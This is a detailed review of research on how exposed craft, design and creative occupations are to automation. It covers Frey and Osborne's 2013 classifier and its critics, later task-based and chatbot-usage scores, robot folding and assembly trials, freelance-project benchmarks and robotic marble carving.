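Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) started from a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, using descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what jobs involve. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming plenty of data and allowing for the tasks to be simplified, and a 0 otherwise. Sewing machine operators, sheet metal workers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools got a 1, while fashion designers, plumbers and hairdressers got a 0.

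To reach the other 632 occupations, they needed something measurable that separated the two groups. They argued that machine learning could already automate almost any task, given enough data, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks. They represented each bottleneck by ratings from O*NET, nine in all:

| Bottleneck | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped or awkward positions |
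| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of the fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

Most of these measures are based on the level of skill a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level and open-heart surgery a high one.

A classifier then learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. It estimates a score f for each occupation, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability:

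P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 2.4 gives about 0.92, and an f of −5.3 gives about 0.005. Frey and Osborne estimated f with a Gaussian process, which assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of f but does not fix the shape of the relationship in advance. A cabinetmaker's probability therefore depends mostly on the labelled occupations with the most similar ratings. For an occupation unlike any of the labelled ones, the estimate moves towards 0.5.

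Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. On average, it had an 89 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen one labelled 0, compared with 83 percent for a simpler linear model. This is good evidence that the workshop labelled occupations consistently, but it cannot show that the labels were right. The final model also overrode some labels, because Frey and Osborne treated them as noisy. For example, it gave waiters, labelled 0, a probability of 0.94 and surveyors, labelled 1, a probability of 0.38.

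Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if they put its probability of automation at 0.7 or above. They found that these occupations held 47 percent of US jobs, and thought machines could take over those jobs within "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, since that also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance.

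### The craft numbers

The appendix lists all 702 occupations. These are the ones closest to craft work:

| Occupation | Computerisation probability |
|---|---|
| Hand sewers | 0.99 |
| Watch repairers | 0.99 |
| Jewellers and precious stone and metal workers | 0.95 |
| Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers | 0.94 |
| Cabinetmakers and bench carpenters | 0.92 |
| Musical instrument repairers and tuners | 0.91 |
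| Stonemasons | 0.89 |
| Tailors, dressmakers and custom sewers | 0.84 |
| Machinists | 0.65 |
| Shoe and leather workers | 0.52 |
| Upholsterers | 0.39 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 |
| Fine artists, including painters, sculptors and illustrators | 0.042 |
| Craft artists | 0.035 |
| Fashion designers | 0.021 |
| Fabric and apparel patternmakers | 0.0049 |

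Fashion designers are the only occupation in this table that the workshop labelled by hand. The classifier extrapolated all the others from occupations with similar ratings.

Most manual trades have high probabilities of automation and most design and art occupations have low ones, which fits the common view that machines will take over exact work and leave creative work to people. However, some similar occupations have implausibly different probabilities. Garment patternmakers are the 26th safest of the 702 occupations, safer than the clergy, although drafting patterns already follows formulas and suits learning machines unusually well. Makers of wooden patterns have a probability of 0.91. A bespoke tailor who drafts, cuts and sews does the work of three occupations in the list, with probabilities of 0.0049, 0.84 and 0.99 respectively. A stone carver would have a probability of 0.89 if classed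 as a stonemason, but 0.042 if classed as a sculptor.

### Why dexterity did not protect the manual crafts

Frey and Osborne counted dexterity as an obstacle to automation and doubted that engineers would fully solve perception and manipulation within a decade or two. Oddly, watch repairers are still near the top of their list of occupations at risk. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average finger dexterity rating was 36 in their low-risk group, 39 in the middle group and 40 in the high-risk group. Between the low-risk and high-risk groups, the average rating for manual dexterity rose from 22 to 36, while the rating for originality fell from 51 to 32.

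In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) traced the problem to the labels. Among the 70 occupations, those labelled automatable needed much less originality and social skill than the rest, but not noticeably less dexterity. The labels therefore gave the classifier little basis for treating dexterity as an obstacle to automation. Across the 698 occupations that Coelli and Borland could match, higher dexterity went with higher predicted risk. They tried two simpler models and still did not find that dexterity protected an occupation.

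Their likely explanation is that the classifier gave jobs requiring nimble hands a higher risk because those jobs tend to require less originality and persuasion. If so, the 0.92 for cabinetmakers mostly reflects cabinetmaking's low ratings for originality and social skill, and is weak evidence of whether a machine could fit a drawer.

Coelli and Borland also point out that a single real bottleneck should be enough to keep an occupation from being automated. If machines cannot sew in a sleeve, it does not matter how little negotiation a tailor does. They doubt that the classifier is flexible enough to represent this.

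### Objections to the labels and the cut-off

Some of the labels look wrong. Workshop participants judged accountants and auditors fully automatable, though the listed tasks for those jobs include interviewing staff and interpreting a firm's results. Coelli and Borland suspect that the participants knew little about some of the jobs they labelled, and that technologists tend to overestimate the effect of technology. Frey and Osborne also do not explain how they combined the participants' opinions.

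The question also biased the answers by asking participants to assume that the data existed. Coelli and Borland object that gathering information is an important part of many jobs. The assumption matters at least as much for crafts, because the data that learning machines lack most are recordings of how skilled workers use touch to work cloth or wood.

The 47 percent figure depends heavily on the cut-off. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, which leaves out the self-employed, 64 percent of jobs are at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, 48 percent with 0.7 and 31 percent with 0.9. Tailors and stonemasons leave the high-risk group if the cut-off rises to 0.9, and machinists and shoe workers join it if the cut-off falls to 0.5.

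Frey and Osborne found that most of their probabilities were near 0 or 1 and interpreted this as two waves of automation with a pause in between. Coelli and Borland think the method produced this pattern, because it started with roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros and used a formula that pushes estimates towards 0 or 1. If so, the middling probabilities for machinists and upholsterers don't indicate when those trades will be automated.

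In *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016) tried to make Frey and Osborne's probabilities easier to dispute by working out which tasks could account for them. They estimated each task's share of a job, then looked for task probabilities that averaged out to the job's probability and were similar for similar tasks. For some jobs, no sensible solution existed. Computer programmers had a probability of 0.48 and application developers 0.04, though many of their tasks are closely related, so the procedure had to give nearly identical tasks opposite probabilities. Tailors and garment patternmakers seem to raise the same problem.

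### The OECD's estimate for individual jobs

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in the OECD working paper *Automation, skills use and training*, kept the earlier study's expert assessment and idea of bottlenecks but estimated the risk for individual jobs. They used the Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report what they do at work. A tailor who spends much of the week advising customers can therefore have a lower risk than one who hems trousers all day.

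A later estimate was much lower. *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (IZA World of Labor, 2018) put about 14 percent of jobs in the 32 participating countries at a probability of automation above 0.7, and another 32 percent between 0.5 and 0.7. The high-risk share ranged from 6 percent in Norway to a third in Slovakia, according to *Automation Trends Around the World* (Business Council of British Columbia, 2018). These figures cover all jobs, so they do not show whether craft jobs became safer or riskier than others.

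An earlier study by Arntz and colleagues used the same kind of survey data and estimated that only 9 percent of US jobs were at risk. Coelli and Borland argue that much of the drop from 47 to 9 percent came from coarse data. Arntz and colleagues could distinguish only 39 groups of occupations, which blurs the differences between individual occupations. Nedelkoska and Quintini used finer groups, which may be one reason their figure is higher.

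People often misread these percentages as forecasts of job losses. Even American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, which urges caution, says they suggest that the number of jobs will fall by 9 to 47 percent.

### How the later scores work

Later researchers mostly score tasks or work activities and then add up the scores, so they no longer need to decide whether machines could do a whole occupation. They differ in how they judge the tasks.

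In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), Michael Webb used patents to score occupations separately for their exposure to robots, software and AI. Webb extracted pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from patents and looked for the same pairs in descriptions of occupational tasks. An occupation is highly exposed if inventors have been patenting machines to do what its workers do. The robot scores were highest in manual work, and the AI scores were highest in skilled occupations.

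In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked people and the language model GPT-4 to judge tasks directly. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. They estimated that about 80 percent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. In the human ratings, about three quarters of the tasks of interpreters and translators were directly exposed. Stonemasons were one of the few occupations with no exposed tasks.

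The International Labour Organization's 2025 index, by Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, also rates tasks, combining the views of workers and experts with predictions by AI models. It groups occupations by the average score of their tasks and by how much those scores vary, to distinguish jobs in which every task is moderately exposed from jobs with a few highly exposed tasks. Clerical jobs score highest, and the manual trades have little or no exposure.

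At Microsoft, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, measured what people actually did with a chatbot. They took about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 and had an AI model match each one to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. A further 100,000 conversations with a thumbs up or down from the user helped them check how well the chatbot had done. In simplified form, an occupation's score is

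score = sum over its activities of (covered × completion × scope × weight)

"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05 percent of use and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations involving the activity in which the chatbot finished the user's task. Scope is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight reflects how important the activity is to the occupation. The final score is the average of two such calculations, one based on what users wanted and one based on what the chatbot did, with physical tasks removed from the second.

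*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) gives proofreaders 0.91 for the covered share of their work, 0.86 for completion and 0.49 for scope, which multiply to about 0.38. For cement masons, the figures are 0.03, 0.92 and 0.39, which multiply to about 0.01. The masons score low because people hardly ever ask a chatbot about anything that masons do. When people did ask, the chatbot finished the task slightly more often than it did for proofreaders.

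Tomlinson and colleagues' scores agree fairly well with those of Eloundou and colleagues (a correlation of 0.73). Tomlinson and colleagues warn that their scores depend heavily on the 0.05 percent threshold and are better for comparing occupations than for judging any one of them.

### The reversal

Broady and colleagues matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to Tomlinson and colleagues' scores for the occupations with the highest and lowest scores. The manual trades, technical writers and proofreaders in this table come from that match. The translators and authors come from the scores that Tomlinson and colleagues first released in July 2025.

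| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cement masons and concrete finishers | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Helpers to painters, plasterers and similar trades | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Floor sanders and finishers | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 0.45 |

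The two columns use different scales, so only the rankings within them can be compared. Building trades went from near the top to the bottom, and translators from the middle to the highest score of any occupation. Writers and authors went from very safe to highly exposed. Proofreaders and technical writers were high on both lists, because Frey and Osborne already expected machines to take over routine text.

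For writers and translators, the change reflects a real shift in what people think machines can do. Frey and Osborne thought producing something new was the easier part of creativity, and they mentioned AARON, a program whose drawings galleries had exhibited. They thought the obstacle was stating people's creative values clearly enough to write them into a program. Generative AI gets round that obstacle by learning from examples.

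The two lists differ on builders and other manual workers mostly because the studies asked different questions. Frey and Osborne asked about all computer-controlled equipment, including robots, whereas Tomlinson and colleagues studied a chatbot. The chatbot study's score of 0.01 for cement masons is therefore compatible with rapid progress in construction robots or with none. The lists don't show that machines have become worse at manual craft, or that researchers have found it safe from automation.

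The evidence for illustrators and designers is less clear than for translators. Tomlinson and colleagues found that Copilot did worst at activities such as generating images and analysing data. The conversations they studied end in September 2024, and image generators have improved a lot since. A score based on a text chatbot from that year probably understates the exposure of people who draw for a living.

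### Scores that allow for robots or for physical danger

*From Occupations to Tasks* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers automation in general, not only chatbots. Five experts assessed about 13,200 task descriptions from American, European and Australian sources. They judged that machines could take over about 31 percent of the tasks, share 50 percent with a person, and do little of the work in 20 percent. The researchers then trained a language model on these labels and estimated that about a quarter of US occupations were at substantial risk in the coming decade.

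The experts worked from a list of six bottlenecks that included both fine motor skill and artistic ability. Both make crafts look harder to automate, but including artistic ability builds the old assumption that creative work is hard to automate into the labels. The paper suggests that "write a report" might be automatable while "write a creative story" might not, a distinction that largely no longer holds for language models. As with Frey and Osborne's classifier, agreement with the experts doesn't make the paper's classifier accurate if the experts are wrong.

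In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026), four language models rated 2,087 work activities for how well AI agents could carry them out and also for how much harm a mistake could do, on a scale from 1 for minor inefficiency to 5 for injury or death. A harm rating of 4, for serious legal trouble, caps an activity's automation score at 0.3, and a rating of 5 sets it to zero. Data scientists scored about 0.70, and physical trades in unpredictable surroundings scored as the most resistant to automation.

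This is close to the idea that craft work can go wrong while it is being made, but the scale mostly measures danger to people and firms. A carver who splits a block of marble loses weeks of work without hurting anyone, which would probably count as a moderate business loss and would not limit the score. The rule also seems too strict for some workshops. Milling machines do dangerous cutting behind guards every day, and nobody requires zero risk of injury before using one.

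Ratings by language models can also depend on which model is used. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the economist Michelle Yin and coauthors found that the same occupation can look highly vulnerable when one model rates it and much less so when another does. *Methodological implications of using machine learning to estimate* (2025), a critique of Frey and Osborne's study, concludes that recent studies of generative AI have many of the same methodological problems.

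Broady and colleagues argue that the original bottlenecks are weakening, including the one that should matter most to manual crafts. They describe robots that combine vision with touch and a sense of their own position, and the humanoid Atlas, which uses a single model for many movements and can recover after dropping an object. If such abilities carry over to workshops, exposure scores based on chatbots will be far too low for cabinetmakers and tailors. However, most of the examples are demonstrations of walking, grasping or moving through clutter, and none involves the fine work that makes a craft hard.

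Almost every score also takes today's list of tasks as given. The International Labour Organization's *Workers' exposure to AI* makes this point, noting that past technologies mainly reorganised work and seldom replaced existing tasks one for one. For example, a rating of how well a machine could stitch canvas into a jacket's chest by hand would not have predicted the switch to glue, which removed the stitching.

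### When AI researchers expected machines to catch up

Frey and Osborne declined to predict when each bottleneck would end, citing the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's failed 1970 prediction that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years. Other researchers have asked AI specialists for dates, but for specific achievements rather than occupations, and few of those achievements resemble a craft.

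In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They combined the answers to estimate when AI would have an even chance of reaching each milestone. The estimates were about six years for a robot to fold laundry as well as a clothing-shop employee, eight or nine years for one to assemble any Lego set from its instructions, and 2053 for AI to do a surgeon's work.

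The dates for creative and language work were just as spread out. Respondents expected machines to translate as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages by 2024. They expected a pop song good enough for the US Top 40 around 2027 and a bestselling novel in 2049. They evidently thought that a long creative work was much further off than a short one, and that folding clothes was easier than either. Unlike Frey and Osborne's list, their forecasts did not simply put manual work first and creative work last.

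The forecast dates have since moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents expected AI to be able to write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's by 2028. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date is 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before.

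The same researchers gave 2116 as the date by which machines could fully automate every occupation. That is 69 years after their date for tasks, although the two ought to be close because occupations are made of tasks. Part of the gap may reflect a belief that some jobs need a human for reasons other than skill, even though respondents were asked to consider only feasibility. Their answers evidently depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or jobs, and a date for any single craft skill would probably be just as sensitive to the question's wording.

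## How machines perform in controlled tests of manual and creative skill

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry as well as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022. Folding has since become a common test for robots that learn, because cloth is hard to handle and a tester can shake out a folded shirt and use it again. Robots now fold clothes reliably after practice, though more slowly than a shop employee, and they still fail at most tasks they have not practised. Generative AI has improved faster. In October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 percent of a set of real freelance projects in design, video, audio and similar work as well as the professionals had. In November 2026, the best system completed 41.3 percent.

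### Folding clothes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports the highest success rate, with robots folding clothes correctly in 118 of 120 attempts. Robots trained only on human demonstrations succeeded 65 percent of the time. Practice pooled across robots raised the rate to 83 percent with 4 robots, 94 percent with 8, and 98 percent with 16.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), from the American company Physical Intelligence, describes a similar method. The robot trains on its own attempts and on corrections by a person who takes over when something goes wrong. A second model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, and the training favours actions that did better than that model predicted. On the two hardest tasks, folding varied clothes and making a double espresso, failures fell by more than half and completed tasks per hour more than doubled.

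Speed against a person is harder to judge because these papers mostly compare robots with other robots, but the time limits give some idea. *$\chi_{0}$* (2026) allows 180 seconds to flatten and fold one T-shirt. The Physical Intelligence team allowed 200 seconds for a T-shirt or a pair of shorts, and 500 for a button-up shirt. *WARP-RM* (2026) allows 240 seconds, twice as long as the slowest demonstration by a person steering the robot's arms. A shop employee folds a T-shirt by hand in well under a minute.

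Success rates also don't measure how good the fold is. *RoboFolDeX* (2026), a folding benchmark, therefore combines the success rate and the time taken with a neatness score from 0 to 5, where 5 means a flat, compact, well-aligned result close to careful human folding.

The survey's laundry milestone requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical shop employee, and robots have probably not met it yet. They have met an easier version by folding familiar kinds of clothing on a laboratory table, after practice, in a few minutes per item.

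Many of the trials are also small. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), a robot folded trousers successfully in 14 of 20 attempts. *FoldNet++* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty in such results. If p is the measured success rate and k the number of trials, the margin is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / (k − 1))

The standard error for the trousers is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 19), or about 0.105. The true rate is therefore probably between 60 and 80 percent, with about a one-in-three chance that it lies outside that range. In four of the six failures, the robot made the first fold correctly but failed on the second.

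### Plugs, stools and tools

Tests of fitting and assembly come closer to what cabinetmakers and machinists do than shirt folding does, because a folded shirt can be a centimetre out and still pass. The fleet experiment included assembling a stool and charging a phone, which presumably meant lining up a small connector. Practice helped most with the phone, where training on demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 16 percent.

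In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of five robot models on 20 set tasks. For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations on the same robot and in the same place they would use for testing, then gave each model 25 attempts. The table shows the best model's result on some of these tasks, along with the fleet and trouser results.

| Task | Successes | Rate | Source |
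|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping with a dustpan and brush | 25 of 25 | 100% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Putting a towel in a basket | 25 of 25 | 100% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Folding clothes | 118 of 120 | 98% | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
| Charging a phone | 117 of 120 | 98% | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
| Assembling a stool | 112 of 120 | 93% | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
| Putting a marker in a holder | 22 of 25 | 88% | Nguyen and colleagues |
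| Folding trousers | 14 of 20 | 70% | *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* |
| Closing a laptop | 17 of 25 | 68% | Nguyen and colleagues |

The robots' failures at closing a laptop are the most instructive for a craft worker, because a near miss isn't good enough in work such as fitting a drawer to a cabinet. One model almost closed the lid in 24 of its 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 7. The best model came close every time and fully closed it in 17. Crude measures of progress make these robots look nearly competent because they count near misses.

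The type of robot also matters. The best model averaged 94 percent over five tasks on a pair of table-mounted arms. On a walking humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks set for that robot, and the models' average progress ranged from 13 to 23 percent.

The stool test comes closest to the 2016 survey's Lego milestone, but a robot that has practised on one stool has not met that milestone, which covers any Lego set.

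None of the 20 set tasks involves cutting, carving or sanding. Testers need hundreds of attempts, so they choose tasks they can reset. They can put cups, drawers and towels back as they were, but they can't restore a carved block of limewood. These tests therefore measure skill mainly where mistakes can be undone, which leaves out most of Pye's workmanship of risk.

Whether a success rate is high enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a product took 40 steps, each with the folding robots' 98.3 percent reliability and no chance to repair an error, it would come out right only about half the time (0.983^40 ≈ 0.50). The same rate is acceptable in a laundry, where someone can refold the occasional badly folded shirt.

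The trials also give little evidence of reliability over months. At three minutes a shirt, 120 attempts would take six hours. Over months in a workshop, grippers wear, lighting changes with the season, and a supplier may switch to a slipperier cloth.

### Sewing

Sewing robots are less advanced than folding robots, and most are closer to programmed automation than to learning machines. *Robotic Automation in Apparel Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that plans the assembly from a digital drawing of the pieces and can sew any flat seam. It uses a camera to track the seam and correct its path as the cloth drifts. The results suggest that it can meet clothing manufacturers' quality requirements.

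*A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (2026) describes another way to simplify the problem, the old approach of changing the material so that the machine doesn't need a tailor's dexterity. The process temporarily stiffens denim so that a vacuum gripper can lift the pieces and cameras can line them up. The paper also reports that the field is still held back because most systems depend on custom tooling or handle only a narrow range of operations, and most sew flat seams. Curved seams in three dimensions remain a barrier to wider use.

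A sleeve seam is curved and three-dimensional, and it joins two edges of different lengths. *Automated Straight-line Sewing of Stretchable Fabrics with Different Lengths* (2026) addresses the difference in length, but only for straight seams. Current research supports the theories that expected sleeve sewing to be automated late.

### Unfamiliar tasks and places

In the trials described so far, the robots had trained on the task they faced. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second test without that advantage, at 124 sites that included homes, libraries, food courts and factories. At each site, a local evaluator made up a task using the objects there and typed an instruction. Two systems attempted it in turn on the same robot, and the evaluator did not know which was which. The evaluators made 5,699 such comparisons between September and October 2026.

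No system succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any of the six task categories, which included handling soft materials and using tools. Together, the systems succeeded on 31 percent of attempts at tasks that evaluators rated easy (1 to 4 out of 10) and 0.4 percent at the hardest (9 or 10). The gap between these results and the 94 percent success rate on practised tasks overstates the value of practice, because the evaluators' tasks were different and perhaps harder. But the gap is far too large for the choice of tasks to be the main explanation, and it fits the judgement in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that robots struggle in unstructured environments.

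A factory that turns the same chair leg all year can record a hundred demonstrations and let a robot practise, but a restorer who receives a different broken chair each week would need the robot to do a new task every time.

In the trials at the 124 sites, general-purpose AI models unexpectedly did better than models built specifically for robots. The three general models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) controlled the robot through a software interface. In 901 direct comparisons, they got further in 394, the specialised models got further in 265, and the rest were ties. This matters because general models are improving quickly for reasons unrelated to robotics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a simulated test of two-armed robots, while its immediate predecessor scored 27.6 percent. Fable 5.2 came out after the trials at the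 124 sites, so the 13 percent ceiling may already be out of date. However, simulated cloth and cups are easier to predict than real ones, so the score probably overstates what the model could do in a kitchen.

### Jokes, music and translation

Broady and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gorenz and Schwarz in which people rated jokes by humans and by ChatGPT 3.5 and found the machine's jokes equally funny or funnier. That model is several generations old, so the result, if anything, understates how well current models would do.

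The results for music were more mixed. In a 2025 study by Fišer, Martin-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, listeners found AI-generated music more arousing but harder to make sense of, and human compositions more familiar. Neither study tested the ability to meet a particular client's needs, which is what professional writers and composers are usually paid for. Listeners judge a joke within seconds and have no brief to compare it with.

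Language models have passed the 2016 survey's milestone for translation. Reaching the survey's milestones for a Top 40 song and a bestselling novel depends on the market as well as on skill. A listening experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about the song, and tests of short jokes are very weak evidence about a book of several hundred pages.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI systems on work that clients typically commission from freelancers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They kept 240 projects from an initial 550 and a few from other sources. Each consists of a written brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the professional's finished work. The typical project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours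 and $633.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work. Three trained evaluators compare each result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the best agent in October 2025, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). About 46 percent of the failures were poor work, some of it childlike, and about 36 percent were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. Others had corrupt files or were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed between 3D views. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertising images, reports, data retrieval and separating a singer's voice from a recording.

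By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, or 99 projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about 21 percent each.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. For the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes budgets of $50 to $150, up to 24 hours of working time, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. That round also added a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, after which the first agent revised it. This setup is a realistic way to use the technology, but it means that the first and later scores were not obtained under the same conditions.

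One project in the test was close to craft work. A client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and needed a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but it failed. On closer inspection, the prongs that hold the stone had a crude, rounded design that the evaluators considered unprofessional. GPT-5.5 did worse on another project, which asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Its picture looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model that should have produced the picture was malformed.

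A judge who looks only at the picture can miss flaws in the underlying files. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it on earlier models, and then tested it on two new ones. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 at 18.8 percent, while human evaluators gave them 6.3 and 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Clients therefore need someone who can open the files and inspect the geometry to check the work, and that person will often be a designer.

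Project length was a poor guide to difficulty for models, which passed projects that took a professional many hours about as often as short ones, or slightly more often. They took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but in mid-2026 they still could not transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game.

The evaluators know which version is the professional's. If this makes them mark machine work more harshly, the scores understate how much of it a client who didn't know its source would accept. The 94 percent agreement rate between evaluators doesn't rule this out, since they could share the bias.

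If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget, a pass rate of 15.8 percent would mean that the client spent about $950 for each acceptable project, more than the $633 average that the professionals charged. At a pass rate of 41.3 percent, the figure would be about $360. Most attempts probably cost less than the cap, which would lower both figures, but neither includes the time spent checking and rejecting the failures. The projects that machines pass may also be ones for which professionals charged less than average.

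The index leaves out work that needs physical labour, direct contact with the client, or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. An illustrator's client often doesn't know what they want until they have seen a draft they don't want, and much of the job is the conversation that follows. The index replaces that conversation with a fixed brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean a machine could do a whole profession. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, also warns against reading 41.3 percent as the share of jobs that will be lost. The results cannot show whether anyone would buy the machine's version, since no client is paying for it.

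### Work that staff would have to accept

Another kind of test uses an employer's own standards. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at their research institute, Epoch AI, do regularly, including graphic design, and scored the results as they would an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. The researchers consider this a failure because, on every task, they would have rejected the work or sent it back if a colleague had submitted it.

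The models had many examples of the institute's style to follow in the design task. Fable 5.1 produced a graphic crammed with information, while a staff designer drew a simple, clean chart. Across the tasks, models did better on clearly defined work than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

The researchers dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the institute now partly automates it. The designer still makes the harder graphics for now. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models that took the test, including the two newest, met the employee standard.

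This result seems to conflict with the 41.3 percent on freelance projects because the two tests measure different things. A freelance project passes if it meets a written brief at least as well as one professional's work did. An employee also has to know the house style, what colleagues already understand, and what to leave out, most of which isn't in any brief. An illustrator who sells single images through a website does work closer to the freelance test, while one who has drawn for the same magazine for ten years works more like an employee.

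Rankings of AI systems against each other are much less informative about craft workers. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* reports that the model leads its nearest rival by 67 points on 55 tasks that involve building interactive 3D scenes. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 60 percent of their direct comparisons. This lead doesn't show how either model compares with a professional 3D artist.

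### Precision, repetition and creativity in the two kinds of test

Repetition helps robots a great deal but generative AI only a little. Robots went from failing almost everything unfamiliar to succeeding more than nine times in ten on some tasks after a hundred demonstrations or a period of practice. Every freelance project in the index is a one-off that the AI agents could not practise beforehand. Making each piece different therefore still gives manual crafts some protection against learning machines, but it gives digital crafts very little, because the model has already learned from a vast number of other people's pieces.

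Both robots and AI models tend to be imprecise, often at the end of a job. Robots stopped with the laptop lid slightly open, and the ring design failed because of its prongs. Digital errors are easier to fix, though, since a designer can redraw four prongs in a few minutes. The newest models also already make more accurate floor plans than models from a few months earlier.

Creativity did not protect some work from automation as forecasters had expected. Logos and advertising images, which most people would call creative, were among the first freelance projects that machines passed. Machines still could not transcribe music in mid-2026, although the task requires an exact ear and no originality. The originality ratings that Frey and Osborne used would have put these tasks in the opposite order. The cluttered chart points to another skill, deciding what to leave out, which those ratings do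 not isolate.

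## Reports from workshops that have brought in learning machines

Researchers seldom test robots on carving or sanding, but workshops have used robots for both, and their reports show fairly clearly which steps the robots took over. In stone carving, robots do the slow early cutting and people finish the surface. In furniture and vehicle plants, robots have taken over much of the sanding, which is a finishing job. The reports are much less useful on employment, because most of the figures come from companies that sell the robots or the goods the robots make.

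### Stone carving in New York and Carrara

Monumental Labs, founded in 2022, carves statues and building ornament in New York. *Monumental Labs Turns to Automation and Robots* (Villardi, 2026) describes the process. Staff scan a clay model or turn a sketch into a 3D model. A programmer chooses the cutting bits, their speed and angle, and the distance between passes, then plots the robot arm's path. The arm cuts for long hours, sometimes overnight. Carvers finish the inside corners, which the bits cannot cut crisply, and remove the faint line that each pass leaves.

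Most of this is programmed automation, and the newer part is the path planning. The founder, Micah Springut, said in February 2026 that slow programming kept the robots idle for about half the day. In October, *Teaching robots to carve marble sculptures*, by company engineer Wiesler (2026), described software that plans the whole job. The software represents the block as a grid of small cubes and tracks the stone the tool has removed. The roughing passes step down through the block one level at a time, with tilted cuts to reach under ears and chins. For the finish, the software compares the simulated roughed-out shape with the design and plans cuts that remove the difference in thin layers. The demonstration piece was a marble rabbit, a standard test shape in computer graphics.

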